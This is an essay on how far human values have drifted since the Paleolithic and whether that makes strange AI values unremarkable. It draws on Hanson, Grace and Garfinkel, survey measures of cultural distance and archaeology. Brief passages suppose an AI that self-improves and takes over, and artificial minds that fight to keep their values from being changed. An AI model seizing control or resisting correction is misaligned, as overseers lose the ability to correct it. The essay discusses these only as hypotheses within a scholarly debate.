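# How Far Human Values Have Changed Since the Paleolithic, and What That Suggests About AI Values

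## The argument that human values have already changed beyond recognition

Value drift is change over time in what a person, a society or an AI system values, whatever the cause and whether or not it is an improvement. Writers on the long-term future worry that later generations and AI systems will care about things that people today would find strange or repugnant. Some of these writers argue that people fear strange AI values too much. They say human values have already changed so much since the Paleolithic, the period of stone tools before farming, that equally strange values in AI systems would be nothing new.

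The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of this view. In 2023 he discussed the dangers of AI with Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, who posted the recording as *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*. In the game designer Frank Lantz's paraphrase, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Grace said it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Hanson replied that values had already changed a great deal over the history of civilization, and would change more even without AI. Grace asked whether human values had really changed that much. Hanson said yes, and named gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology.

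Grace then suggested that much of this change might be in instrumental values (things people value because they help to obtain something else), and that a core of final values (things people value for their own sake) might have stayed roughly the same. Her example of a core value was experiencing happiness. Hanson answered that ancient people did not care much about happiness compared with people now.

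He also argued that people today cannot reliably tell which of their own goals are fundamental and which are means to something else. The summary of the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a session where Hanson spoke, likewise describes values as diverse even within one person and often hard to determine. Hanson used the point to ask how anyone could judge that an AI system has the wrong goals. But it also weakens his own answer to Grace, because if living people cannot identify their final values, nobody can be very sure that the final values of the dead were different.

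### Hanson's three assumptions

Hanson had set out the argument in writing that spring. He assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, meaning that people raised in different cultures come to want and believe very different things. He also assumes that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly followed those of technological and economic change. Finally, he assumes that these rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which he thinks both past trends and the best available theories suggest.

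Together, these assumptions imply that our descendants will probably soon have very different cultures, and with them different values, beliefs and behavior. Human plasticity means there is no nearby limit on how far people can change. The historical record shows that they do change, at a rate tied to something measurable. If change accelerates as expected, people alive today might live to see these very different cultures.

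Hanson calls such descendants "unaligned". AI researchers normally call a system aligned when it does what its builders or users want, and Hanson argues that by this standard the ordinary human future was never going to be aligned either. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), written after the conversations, he adds that human descendants with different values might seize property or even lives from earlier generations, and might hide their intentions until they were ready. People fear the same things from AI, but none of the three assumptions involves AI. Hanson does grant some differences. He accepts, for example, that a single AI system that very suddenly improved itself and took over, the scenario that frightens people most, would be less likely than a whole world of successors to respect the property of the humans it had overtaken.

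### The time scale

The argument covers a very long period, and most of that period came before farming. The table counts 25 years to a generation.

| Point in time | Years ago | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomically modern humans appear | about 200,000 | 8,000 |
| Hanson's starting point | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| The Paleolithic ends and farming begins | about 12,000 | 480 |
| The first states and writing appear | about 5,000 | 200 |
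| Industrialization begins | about 250 | 10 |

For most of these generations the economy barely grew. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) reports that roughly 190,000 years passed between the first anatomically modern humans and the transition to farming, and that sustained economic progress was rare in that time. Population density depended more on climate than on better ways of getting food.

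This matters because Hanson ties cultural change to economic change. Lantz reports that in another of the conversations, with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Hanson said the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. A few hundred years ago, he said, it took about 1,000 years to double, and 20,000 years ago about 250,000. A fiftyfold acceleration from today would cut the doubling time to under four months. If culture kept pace, a decade would then bring as much cultural change as five centuries do at the present rate.

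The same figures imply little economic growth in the Paleolithic, which covers about 88,000 of Hanson's 100,000 years. With a doubling time of 250,000 years, the economy would have grown over that period by a factor of 2^(88/250), or about 1.28. It would have doubled nearly a dozen times in the farming era, and today it grows by 28% in a little over five years. So if values had followed the economy closely, people at the start and end of those 88,000 years would have differed about as much as people living five years apart do now, which is hard to believe after some 3,500 generations.

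Hanson says only that the rates "roughly" track each other, so this does not refute him. But he has to concede either that culture can change a good deal while the economy stands still, which would make economic growth a poor guide to how fast values will change in future, or that nearly all of the change happened in the last 480 generations. Economic data cannot easily settle which is true. A study of long-run output from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts its series in 10,000 BCE because the numbers become especially conjectural much further back. The same study places the origin of language only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Many researchers would put it far earlier, but if the study is right, more than half of Hanson's period passed before people could argue about values at all.

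### Whether any generation has chosen its future

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, drew on the same history to make a different point. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, he questioned the common worry that AI will cause humanity to lose control of its future. In his view humanity never had that control. Over the last ten thousand years no one decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that divisions between the sexes would harden. The modern world came about in much the same way, and hardly anyone understood it as it was happening. Garfinkel allows that some people, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. But so long as competition or random drift stays strong, he thinks,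 no generation really gets to choose. (Random drift is change that chance alone produces, with no tendency towards any particular value. It is only one of the possible causes of value drift, and the similar names cause a good deal of confusion.)

Garfinkel proposed some more specific versions of the worry. AI might leave even the most powerful individuals with unusually little influence over their own lives, or leave future people unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating and then locking certain things in.

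Lock-in, the opposite danger to value drift, occurs when one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. Lantz illustrates the contrast with his game *Universal Paperclips*. The player is an AI system that wants only to make paperclips, and its main opponents are the Drifters, its offspring whose values have changed. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson explains why a designer might want lock-in. A mind can repair damaged memories or beliefs through further experience and thought, but a mind whose deep values have changed will not want to change them back. People who think about designing minds have therefore long presumed that artificial minds would fight hard to keep their values fixed.

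One commenter on Garfinkel's post doubted that human values would drift arbitrarily far without further technology. The commenter wrote that the values of humans 150,000 years ago (some 6,000 generations), humans now and "ems", the emulated human brains running on computers that Hanson imagines in his book *The Age of Em*, did not feel "all that different on some more absolute scale". This is the most direct denial of Hanson's answer to Grace, and like his answer it is an impression.

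Garfinkel conceded that values would "certainly not" drift arbitrarily far, and that technology, above all farming and modern industry, had changed the world much more than random value drift had. People did not take up farming because they had become more tolerant of slavery or less egalitarian. The changes in values that did occur seemed to him largely a result of technological and economic change. But he still thought AI might open up possibilities that people today would endorse much less than what future humans would otherwise choose, as he thought farming had done from the standpoint of hunter-gatherers.

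### The argument as numbered premises

The list below gives a version of the argument that draws on both Hanson and Garfinkel. They were answering different questions, and neither wrote the argument out as a list.

1. Human values today are very far from those of Paleolithic people.
2. Reasoning did little to produce that change.
3. Change of the same kind will continue, with or without advanced AI.
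4. Change in which AI systems come to hold the values is one more case of it.

The conclusion is that strange AI values would be nothing new, and so give no special cause for alarm.

Archaeology and anthropology supply most of the evidence on how far values have moved. Graves, ornaments and campsites show some of what Paleolithic people did. Studies of recent foragers, people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering, suggest what Paleolithic people may have wanted. Written law and surveys cover only later periods. Judging how far values have moved also requires a scale for value distance, meaning how far apart two sets of values are. The change since the Paleolithic could look enormous on a scale that ends at the most unusual society anthropologists have described, but tiny on one that extends to an agent that wants nothing but paperclips. Hanson and Garfinkel's commenter might agree about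 every historical fact and still disagree about whether values have moved "very far". The comparison with AI works only if the distance from Paleolithic people to us and the distance from us to AI systems are measured on the same scale.

Hanson argues that reason had "only a modest influence on past changes in human values". According to Lantz, Hanson thinks the main force was selection, in which some values spread because they help their holders survive, grow or attract imitators. Hanson's account of how "forager values" gave way to "farmer values" is an example. The computer scientist David Duvenaud gives a more recent one in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete, and that states that no longer need their citizens may drop it.

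Chance may also explain some of the change in values. Another commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, even where climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel accepted the example but still guessed that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of 1000 CE would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BCE.

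The harder problem is that selection, circumstance and reasoning can be difficult to tell apart. A family that takes up farming and comes to value saving over sharing may be following a custom that happened to spread, or may have worked out that stored grain has to last the winter. Hanson himself observes that people who worry more about AI than about human descendants tend to see human change as an appropriate response to new conditions. If they are right about much of the past, the premise about reasoning is doubtful even if philosophical argument changed values very little.

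Growth trends are the main evidence for forecasting whether such change will continue. It will continue only if values are not locked in, and Hanson takes the possibility of lock-in seriously. According to Lantz, he fears that humanity will coordinate worldwide to keep its descendants' values close to present ones, and will never leave the solar system as a result.

Human history provides the least evidence on whether AI is one more case of this kind of change. That depends on how AI systems acquire values, and on whether something in human beings has kept human change within bounds. Garfinkel suspects that biology has, by creating "at least very strong biases toward certain values". AI systems need not share those biases, so he can accept most of the history and still regard AI as a natural thing to worry about. Readers of Grace's post raised a similar objection. One listed a child's laughter,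 music, spring sunshine and a good meal as parts of a human core that a history of cultural conflict leaves out, and argued that raising children works only because of how the human brain grows and learns. Hanson does not expect any unmodifiable core to limit human change much, and he expects early AI systems to share many of our values because companies will build them to fill human roles.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because a change can have many precedents and still be bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that anyone who accepts Hanson's history has reason to want more control over human drift too. Hanson himself is more worried about drift than the argument might suggest. In 2023 he preferred a future of very strange descendants to one that stands still, but in a later interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural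 Drift*, he calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower, says "we broke it", and treats the resulting drift as a threat to civilization.

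## Deciding what counts as a change in values and how large it is

Much of the dispute depends on two choices that come before any evidence: which changes in human life count as changes in values, and how big a change has to be to count as "very far". Hanson's forecast in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* covers values, beliefs and behavior together. Beliefs and behavior have certainly changed enormously since the Paleolithic, but whether values have changed as much depends on how one separates them from the other two.

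### Final and instrumental values

One can test whether people value something for its own sake by imagining that it no longer brings them anything else and asking whether they would still want it. Mowshowitz applied roughly this test to Greek religion. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Hanson that much ancient worship was transactional, and that people who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would be fine with stopping if they learned those reasons no longer applied. If so, the end of the cult was a change of method, and the final values behind it, such as health or a good harvest, could have stayed the same.

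Hanson replied that most people's attitudes to things like marriage, children, nation and war "aren't functional, in their own heads". A custom may have spread because it made families stronger, while the people who followed it thought it was right whatever its effects. For them it was a final value. So evidence that a Paleolithic custom was useful does not show that people kept it only because it was useful.

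Grace's view that core values have not changed relies on the same distinction. She would not mind losing her taste for broccoli as long as she still liked what she ate. By that standard, diets could change completely without changing the underlying value. Wanting profit also seemed instrumental to her, because what people really want is for others to like them. Hanson answered that people cannot tell which is the means and which is the end. They may want others to like them so that they can make profits. He said they do not even know whether they want sex in order to have babies or babies in order to have sex.

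Grace agreed, but said she could still reject a world where the only thing that happened was that a number in a ledger grew. That seems right, because a person can notice that something she cares about is missing without being able to list everything she cares about. This point helps her less in the argument about history, because people's uncertainty about their final values weakens her case as well as Hanson's.

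Researchers can at least study her example, happiness, in living people. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports on two sets of surveys, one of 7,167 people in 41 countries and one of 12,819 people in 49. Participants said how an ideal or perfect person would answer questions about satisfaction with life. The ideal level varied systematically with how "WEIRD" a country was, meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. This makes it more plausible that, as Hanson remarked, ancient people cared less about happiness. But people who want less happiness than Americans do may still want some of it for its own sake. The surveys therefore count against Grace's view if she means that people have always given happiness the same weight, but not if she means only that they have always valued it.

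### Values and factual beliefs

Suppose the people of a village kill a captive every spring because they believe the rains will otherwise fail and their children will starve. Their descendants learn what causes rain, and stop. The practice has changed, but the descendants may care about their children and about captives exactly as much as their ancestors did.

We can write V(B) for what people with values V do when they hold beliefs B. The village has gone from V₁(B₁) to V₂(B₂), and only those two cases can be observed. To tell whether values changed, we need to consider V₁(B₂), what the old villagers would have done if they had understood the weather, and V₂(B₁), what their descendants would do if they believed in the sacrifice. If the old villagers would have stopped and the descendants would start again, beliefs explain the whole change. If the old villagers would have stopped but the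 descendants would rather face the famine than kill a captive, values have changed as well, even though the new belief was enough to end the practice.

C. S. Lewis made a claim of this kind in his wartime BBC talks. As Splice Today's *The Case for Witch Hunts* recounts, he said that the English, who had been executing witches three hundred years earlier, stopped only because "we do not believe there are such things". In the notation above, he was claiming that V₂(B₁) equals V₁(B₁), so modern people with the old beliefs would act as people did then. This is probably too strong, because a modern English court that believed in witchcraft would still require proof that the accused had practiced it, and English courts no longer hang even murderers. Beliefs explain much of the change, but some of it looks like a change in values.

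Beliefs can also change values, which makes the two harder to separate. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson writes that standard decision theory holds basic values constant as a person learns about the world, but that human values change with learning. (One commenter who had studied decision theory objected that it requires constant values only within a single decision problem.) Hanson listed 16 possible causes of modern value change and ran polls on which mattered most. Of the causes that loosen old values, the one respondents ranked highest was doubt about the supernatural beliefs tied to those values. He admits that polls of historians would have been better, so the result mainly shows what his respondents find plausible. But if they are right, many people dropped a factual belief first and then stopped caring about things they had once valued for their own sake, and counting this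 only as a change in beliefs would miss a real change in values.

### Norms, behavior and averages

A norm is a shared rule in a society about what people should or may do. People often break norms, and behavior can change while the norm stays the same. For example, better policing may make murder rarer even though people condemn it as much as before. Laws and sermons are mostly evidence of norms, while a skeleton with a spear wound is evidence of behavior and doesn't show whether the community approved.

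Norms can also differ from what individuals privately care about. *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* treats culture as a hidden system of values that justifies a society's institutions, and does not assume that the society's members share those values. By that definition, a country's culture could change when it abolishes its monarchy, even if hardly anyone's personal priorities have changed.

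Averages also leave out how much people differ. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, point out that Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a well-known scale of individualism, although Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values. A society could likewise go from near-agreement to bitter division without any change in its average. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, therefore recommend describing a culture by how many of its members hold each priority.

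How large a change looks also depends on how much people within a society differ. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the variance in what individuals value. If the true figure is 10%, the standard deviation between countries is about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) of the standard deviation between people. A society whose average moved by two of the between-country standard deviations would then have moved by only 0.63 of the between-person one. That would be a very large change compared with the differences between countries, but the new average member would stand at only about the 74th percentile of the old population, so about a quarter of the old members already held values at least that far in the same direction.

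### Songs, genres and music

Hanson used music to explain the problem of levels to Grace. Someone might accept the loss of a particular song as long as people still like hip hop, or the loss of hip hop as long as people still like music, or the loss of music as long as people enjoy something similarly complex, difficult and expressive. Few people today know any song from 1,000 years ago, so the change has been almost total at the level of songs but zero at the level of music.

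Hanson said it bothered him that no principle tells people where to stop. Grace answered that whatever you value, you have a reason to preserve. This does not name a level, but it suggests looking for one by asking what substitute a person would accept. A listener who is happy with any good tune values music, while a churchgoer who would grieve for the old hymns, however good the new ones were, values those hymns. Hanson objects that one can infer people's values from their choices only for options close to those they have faced. Nobody has had to choose between music and some unknown replacement for it, and he has no strong intuitions about such distant choices.

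Hanel and colleagues tested something similar on living people. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe situations in which values such as equality, loyalty or protecting the environment mattered, and what the people in those situations did. The typical behaviors differed between countries in several ways and varied a lot within each one. In a second study, 677 participants were able to match behaviors to the values they came from, even when only people in another country had mentioned those behaviors. So the participants largely agreed on what the values meant but thought of different examples. The researchers had chosen values whose examples they expected to vary, and students in different countries may be more alike than the general populations are, so the contrast may not be the same size for other values or people.

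Describing values too abstractly can hide important changes. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier work in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported equality between men and women less strongly. In Turkey, the two attitudes were slightly negatively related. A historian who recorded only how much people valued "equality" would miss this difference. No historical evidence could contradict a statement as abstract as "people pursue what they find worthwhile", which would also be true of an AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips.

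### Measuring the distance between societies

After choosing which values to compare and at what level, one still needs a way to measure how far they differ. Muthukrishna and colleagues built a measure for present-day societies, the cultural fixation index. They adapted it from a population genetics index of how far two populations differ in their gene variants, replacing genes with survey questions and variants with answers. They used World Values Survey data from nationally representative samples, covering 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014.

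For a single question, the index is (H_T − H_G) / H_T. H_T is the probability that two people drawn at random from both countries combined give different answers, and H_G is the same probability for two people from the same country. If half of each country says yes, H_T and H_G are equal and the index is 0. If everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no, two people from the same country never differ, so the index is 1. If a third of one country and two thirds of the other say yes, H_T is 0.5, H_G is about 0.44 and the index is 0.11. The overall distance combines all the questions.

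When the two countries together split evenly on a yes/no question, as in these examples, the index is the square of the gap between their answers, so doubling the index widens the gap by only about 41%. The last column of the table uses this rule to turn each distance into a split on one such question.

| Comparison | Index | Share saying yes in each place |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of the United States, on average | 0.01 | 45% and 55% |
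| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 42% and 58% |
| Regions of India, on average | 0.11 | 33% and 67% |
| United States and Japan | 0.115 | 33% and 67% |
| United States and China | 0.150 | 31% and 69% |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 26% and 74% |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 | 24% and 76% |

Regions of India are about as far apart in values as the United States and Japan. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are further from each other than the United States is from any country in the data. Similarly, Paleolithic foragers and early farmers might both be very far from us and just as far from each other.

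Every distance from the United States or China is below 0.3, which Muthukrishna and colleagues read as a sign that cultures have more in common than not. But the distance between two countries could reach 1 only if each country were unanimous on every question and the two always disagreed, so we should expect low numbers. The researchers merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" to avoid mistaking habits of answering for differences in values, but this also removes real differences of degree.

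The index is somewhat related to behavior. People in countries it places further from the United States give blood less often and return fewer lost wallets, and their diplomats ran up more unpaid parking tickets in New York. The correlations are between about 0.4 and 0.5 in size, so distance from the United States accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in these behaviors.

A different measure gives a very different impression of the same survey. In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) trained computer models to predict which of two countries a respondent came from, using answers to up to 189 questions. When the United States was compared with each of 59 other countries, the models were right 95.5% of the time on average, against 50% by chance. With only ten questions about personal values, accuracy fell to 73% for the United States and Japan and 75%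 for the United States and China.

These results are compatible with the low index values, because two societies can overlap heavily on every question and still be easy to tell apart when many answers are combined. If a third of people in one country and two thirds in another say yes to a question, guessing a person's country from that answer would be right 67% of the time. Guessing from the answers to thirty unrelated questions with the same split would be right about 97% of the time.

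The measures also differ on which countries are close. On the index, Sweden is further from China than Malaysia (0.186 against 0.156), but in the models of Liew and colleagues, Sweden is among the countries closest to China and Malaysia is among the most distant. Religion seems to explain much of this difference. Belief in God was the most useful question in about a third of the comparisons with China, and having signed a petition was the most useful in about half of those with the United States. Belief in God is largely a factual belief and signing a petition is a behavior, so even a very accurate measure of cultural distance may not be measuring values.

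### How far is far?

A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose people's values vary along 10 dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, and the human average has moved by 0.4 on each since the Paleolithic. The total distance is the square root of 10 × 0.4², or 1.26.

If living societies vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each dimension, the shift is two standard deviations on all ten. If the dimensions are also independent and each follows a bell curve, fewer than one living society in 50,000 would lie that far from the average. By this standard, Paleolithic values were further from today's average than those of any living society an anthropologist could expect to find.

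The distance between two random sets of values gives a baseline for judging the size of the shift. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the typical distance between two random points in n dimensions is about √(n/6). An AI system might also differ from humans along dimensions where human values have never changed, and each of these increases the random distance but not the human shift.

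| Yardstick | Typical distance | Human shift of 1.26 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two living societies, 10 dimensions | 0.89 | 141% |
| Two random points, 10 dimensions | 1.29 | 98% |
| Two random points, 100 dimensions | 4.08 | 31% |
| Two random points, 1,000 dimensions | 12.9 | 10% |

The history is the same in every row. It is equally reasonable to say that values shifted by more than the gap between two living societies and that they moved a tenth of the way to a random mind, so "far" has no meaning without a stated comparison.

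The random points suggest an answer to a puzzle Hanson raises in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*. The people he asked worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans because they presumed that such humans would still share far more of our values, and he thought they could not really explain why. They were right if there are many dimensions on which all human societies are in nearly the same place, and nobody would notice those dimensions by comparing one human society with another. The random points don't forecast what AI systems will value, though, and Hanson would say that nobody is going to build one at random.

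The variation among living societies, against which the shift is measured, can also change. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement on values across countries. The psychologist Greenfield (2013) doubts that they would have found this some decades earlier, because cities, schools and the internet have since made countries more alike while making people within each country more varied. If the standard deviation between societies fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the same shift in the example would measure four standard deviations instead of two.

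Several errors come from switching yardsticks in the middle of an argument:

- **Using one "far" for two distances.** If someone measures human change against living societies and AI values against possible minds, the first is no precedent for the second. In the example with 100 or 1,000 dimensions, the distance between random minds is three to ten times the human shift.
- **Treating a small share as a small matter.** A shift of 10% of the random distance sounds trivial, but it could include the rise or the end of slavery.
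- **Describing history by its songs and AI by its music.** Hanson counts fashion and cosmology among the human values that have changed. To reassure Grace about AI, he said that future systems would carry on human disputes such as Plato against Aristotle, which people "have been arguing about forever". If a lasting dispute links us to AI systems, it also links us to the ancient Greeks.
- **Counting beliefs on one side only.** If the end of witch trials is a change in human values, then an AI system that acts differently from us only because it knows more has different values too.
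- **Comparing an average with an extreme.** The average Paleolithic forager will seem familiar beside the strangest AI system anyone can imagine. The strangest forager might not seem familiar beside an ordinary one.

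## Working out what Paleolithic people valued

Surveys measure value distance from people's answers, but there are no recorded answers from Paleolithic people. Researchers therefore estimate what they valued from archaeological finds and from the lives of recent foragers. The finds come from Paleolithic people themselves, but they are only traces of behavior, mostly behavior that involved stone or bone. Recent foragers can explain why they act as they do, but they are modern people, and their way of life may differ a lot from that of foragers 50,000 years ago.

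### Care, burial and killing

Sungir, a burial site east of Moscow, is about 34,000 years old. One grave held a man whose clothes, now rotted away, were decorated with about 3,000 mammoth ivory beads. He probably died from a wound that cut the vertebra just below his neck. Another grave held two children, with more than 10,000 beads between them and spears made of straightened tusk. One of the children had short, bowed thigh bones. The site is relevant to burial, killing and care, but in each case it is much easier to establish what happened than what anyone valued.

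Modern attempts to copy the beads suggest that each took an hour to carve. At that rate, the children's beads alone took more than three years of eight-hour days. The people of Sungir plainly cared about something other than getting food, but it is hard to tell what. The children may have inherited high rank, since they were too young to have earned it. Their parents may have been grieving, or the community may have believed that the dead needed ornaments in an afterlife. Archaeologists see only what people did, and they cannot infer people's values from that without knowing what those people believed.

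Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, treat Sungir and similar graves as evidence of inequality. Their other examples include Arene Candide in Italy, where a teenager was buried in a cap of shells about 28,000 years ago, and Saint-Germain-la-Rivière in France, where a woman was buried with about 70 deer teeth about 19,000 years ago. The goods in such graves were often rare or exotic and took time and skill to make, and among recent foragers such goods are associated with wealth and inequality. They acknowledge that archaeologists still dispute what the graves mean. Most of the sites are in Europe or around the Mediterranean and less than about 35,000 years old, so they provide little evidence about the 65,000 years before that.

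The best-known evidence of care is the skeleton of Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man who died in what is now northern Iraq around 50,000 years ago. He had lost the use of his right arm and probably the sight of one eye, but he lived for years after his injuries healed. At Romito in southern Italy, a teenager with a form of dwarfism lived among foragers at the very end of the Paleolithic. Both probably needed help. But the anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler objected in 1991 to inferring compassion from such skeletons, because a disabled person may do plenty of useful work, and because survival doesn't show whether companions were kind or merely tolerant.

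Abandonment is also hard to detect. People whose band left them behind soon died, often far from the caves where archaeologists dig, so the skeletons we have probably over-represent people who got help. The Debrief's *New Study Debunks the Myth of Truly “Egalitarian” Societies in Human History* notes that some recent societies with a reputation for equality abandoned their infirm or disabled members. The skeletons are good evidence that some Paleolithic people received care, but not that any community thought everyone should receive it.

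The evidence of killing is the most uneven. Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile valley in Sudan, is at least 13,400 years old. Researchers re-examined its 61 skeletons in 2021 and found injuries on 41, including women and children. Some people had both healed and unhealed wounds, which suggests repeated raids rather than a single massacre. Hardly any other Paleolithic site shows this much violence. The archaeologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli reviewed more than 2,900 skeletons over 10,000 years old and, apart from those at Jebel Sahaba, found signs of violence on only four, or about 0.14%. From comparisons with other mammals, the ecologist José María Gómez and colleagues estimated that other people killed about 2% of early humans. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated that war caused about 14% of deaths among foragers.

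The highest of these figures is 100 times the lowest, partly because the researchers counted different things. Most of the skeletons Bowles used date from after the Paleolithic, and archaeologists are more likely to report on violence at sites where they have found some, so his figure is probably too high for the period. Haas and Piscitelli's is surely too low, because many of the skeletons consist of only a few fragments, and because a spear in the belly may leave no mark on bone. If only a third of killings marked a bone, and only a quarter of the remains were complete enough to show it, the true rate would be 12 times the observed one, or about 1.7%.

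Singh and Glowacki note that some researchers conclude war was a regular part of ancestral life, while others conclude it appeared only about 10,000 years ago. The two themselves think it varied from place to place, which fits one cemetery with many violent deaths among hundreds of sites with less evidence of violence. We would not know how people felt about killing even if we had an exact count of violent deaths. The man at Sungir may have died in a raid, a quarrel or an accident. His own band may also have executed him, in which case his killers were enforcing a norm rather than breaking one.

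### The standard picture and Boehm's account of it

To get from bones to norms, researchers usually turn to recent foragers. The standard picture of them goes back to *Man the Hunter*, a 1966 symposium of anthropologists. In Singh and Glowacki's summary, people before farming lived in bands of up to several dozen. They moved often, stored little and owned little, and they shared food as insurance against bad luck. People of the same age and sex treated one another as equals, and cooperation rarely went far beyond the band. (The historian Ian Morris likewise makes dislike of hierarchy central to forager values.)

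The anthropologist Christopher Boehm tried to explain how such bands stay equal. Boehm (2000), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, argues that their members do have a wish to dominate. Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all compete for rank, so their common ancestor of about five million years ago probably did too, and foragers have inherited the tendency like everyone else. But people also dislike being dominated, and the weaker members of a band can combine against anyone who tries to dominate them. In a passage reposted in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, he calls the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the rank and file dominate the people who would otherwise dominate them.

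A band can rebel against a domineering member by criticizing, ostracizing, expelling or even executing him. Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, adds that hunting weapons made such rebellions safer, since a weak man with a spear can kill a strong one from a distance.

Hunting also gave people a reason to want equal shares. Suppose a hunter brings down large game on one day in ten. A family that relies on him alone will get no meat in about 35% of ten-day periods. If ten such hunters share everything and their luck is independent, their families will get no meat in only about one in 38,000 of those periods. Even a completely selfish family would want a rule that everyone shares, and nobody in the band strong enough to break it.

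In Boehm's account, equality was a norm that people enforced on one another, though many of those who enforced it would have liked to be on top. He treats self-interest as only part of the motive, because foragers also talk about what is good for the whole band. The equality he describes is limited to adult men, and he sets aside domination within families.

In *Fiercely Egalitarian* (2025), Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues tested the account against 666 passages of ethnography on four African peoples. Three of them, the Mbuti, the San and the Hadza, move often and eat most food soon after they get it. In all three, people joined together to put down anyone who acted superior. The Mbuti and San used ridicule, songs about the offender and, rarely, exile. The Hadza relied more on moving away, and on everyone knowing that an angry man has a bow and poisoned arrows. The Okiek, who hold rights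 to tracts of land and the honey on them, had fewer such checks.

These results don't show that foragers in general are like this. Thomson and colleagues began with a worldwide search, and the first 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality. They recognized that their search terms, which concerned prestige and social classes, might have caused this. They then concentrated on African groups because those groups had a reputation for strong equality.

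### How far recent foragers can stand in for Paleolithic ones

Singh and Glowacki argue that the standard picture is based on the foragers who survived into modern times, as if they were typical. Farmers took over rich places such as the Nile valley, and foragers lasted longest elsewhere. Two studies tested whether foragers were left with poorer land by comparing plant growth in the lands of foragers and farmers, and found no difference. But both studies left out industrial societies, which now occupy many of the best river valleys. Plant growth is also a poor measure of food, because much of what grows in a rainforest is wood.

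Most of the foragers whom anthropologists studied had also long dealt with farmers. By one estimate, the Mbuti got 60% of their calories by trading with them. Researchers have most often used the Ju/'hoansi, a San people of the Kalahari, as a stand-in for Paleolithic people. An anthropologist who worked in one of their areas in the 1950s found that leaders had no power to coerce anyone. But a 1928 report said leaders had "considerable influence", and both accounts described leadership as hereditary and open only to men. Singh and Glowacki suggest that leaders lost authority when Bantu-speaking herders moved in during the 1920s. If so, some of the egalitarianism that seemed ancient was only a few decades old.

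Singh and Glowacki's other evidence is a table of foragers in 34 regions who lived in one place for much or all of the year. Among the Calusa of Florida, for example, the Spanish in the 1500s described a hereditary ruler who collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages, and the society's wealth came mostly from fish and shellfish. They coded 17 of the 34 cases as having substantial inequality and 15 as having large groups. Such societies tend to appear where food is dense, rich and predictable.

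The table leaves little doubt that foragers can build hierarchies. It is weaker evidence that Paleolithic foragers did, because only five of the 34 cases begin more than 12,000 years ago. Singh and Glowacki mark two of those five as unequal, and the older one, on the Russian plain, goes back only 18,000 years. For earlier times they rely mainly on 27 African sites between about 130,000 and 40,000 years old, where people ate shellfish and other dependable foods. They infer that similar food would have produced similar societies. That is a reasonable guess, but shells are evidence only of diet. They also point out that the sea is now 120 meters higher than at the height of the last ice age, so the most promising coastal sites may be under water.

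A few rich places could have held a large share of Paleolithic people. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 patches of land of equal size. In 499 of them, people live at the density of the Ju/'hoansi, 10 to 16 per 100 square kilometers. In the other, they live at the density of the most crowded foragers of New Guinea, 2,500 per 100 square kilometers. That one patch would hold between a quarter and a third of all the people. So even if most Paleolithic societies were equal, a large minority of Paleolithic people could have lived under chiefs.

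Boehm wrote in 2000 that there was no evidence of settled humans as recently as 25,000 years ago, and he later left settled foragers out of a database of 150 societies that he considered suitable models for the Paleolithic. This exclusion partly explains why the societies in his sample look so alike. The sample can show what mobile bands have in common, but not whether everyone in the Paleolithic lived in one.

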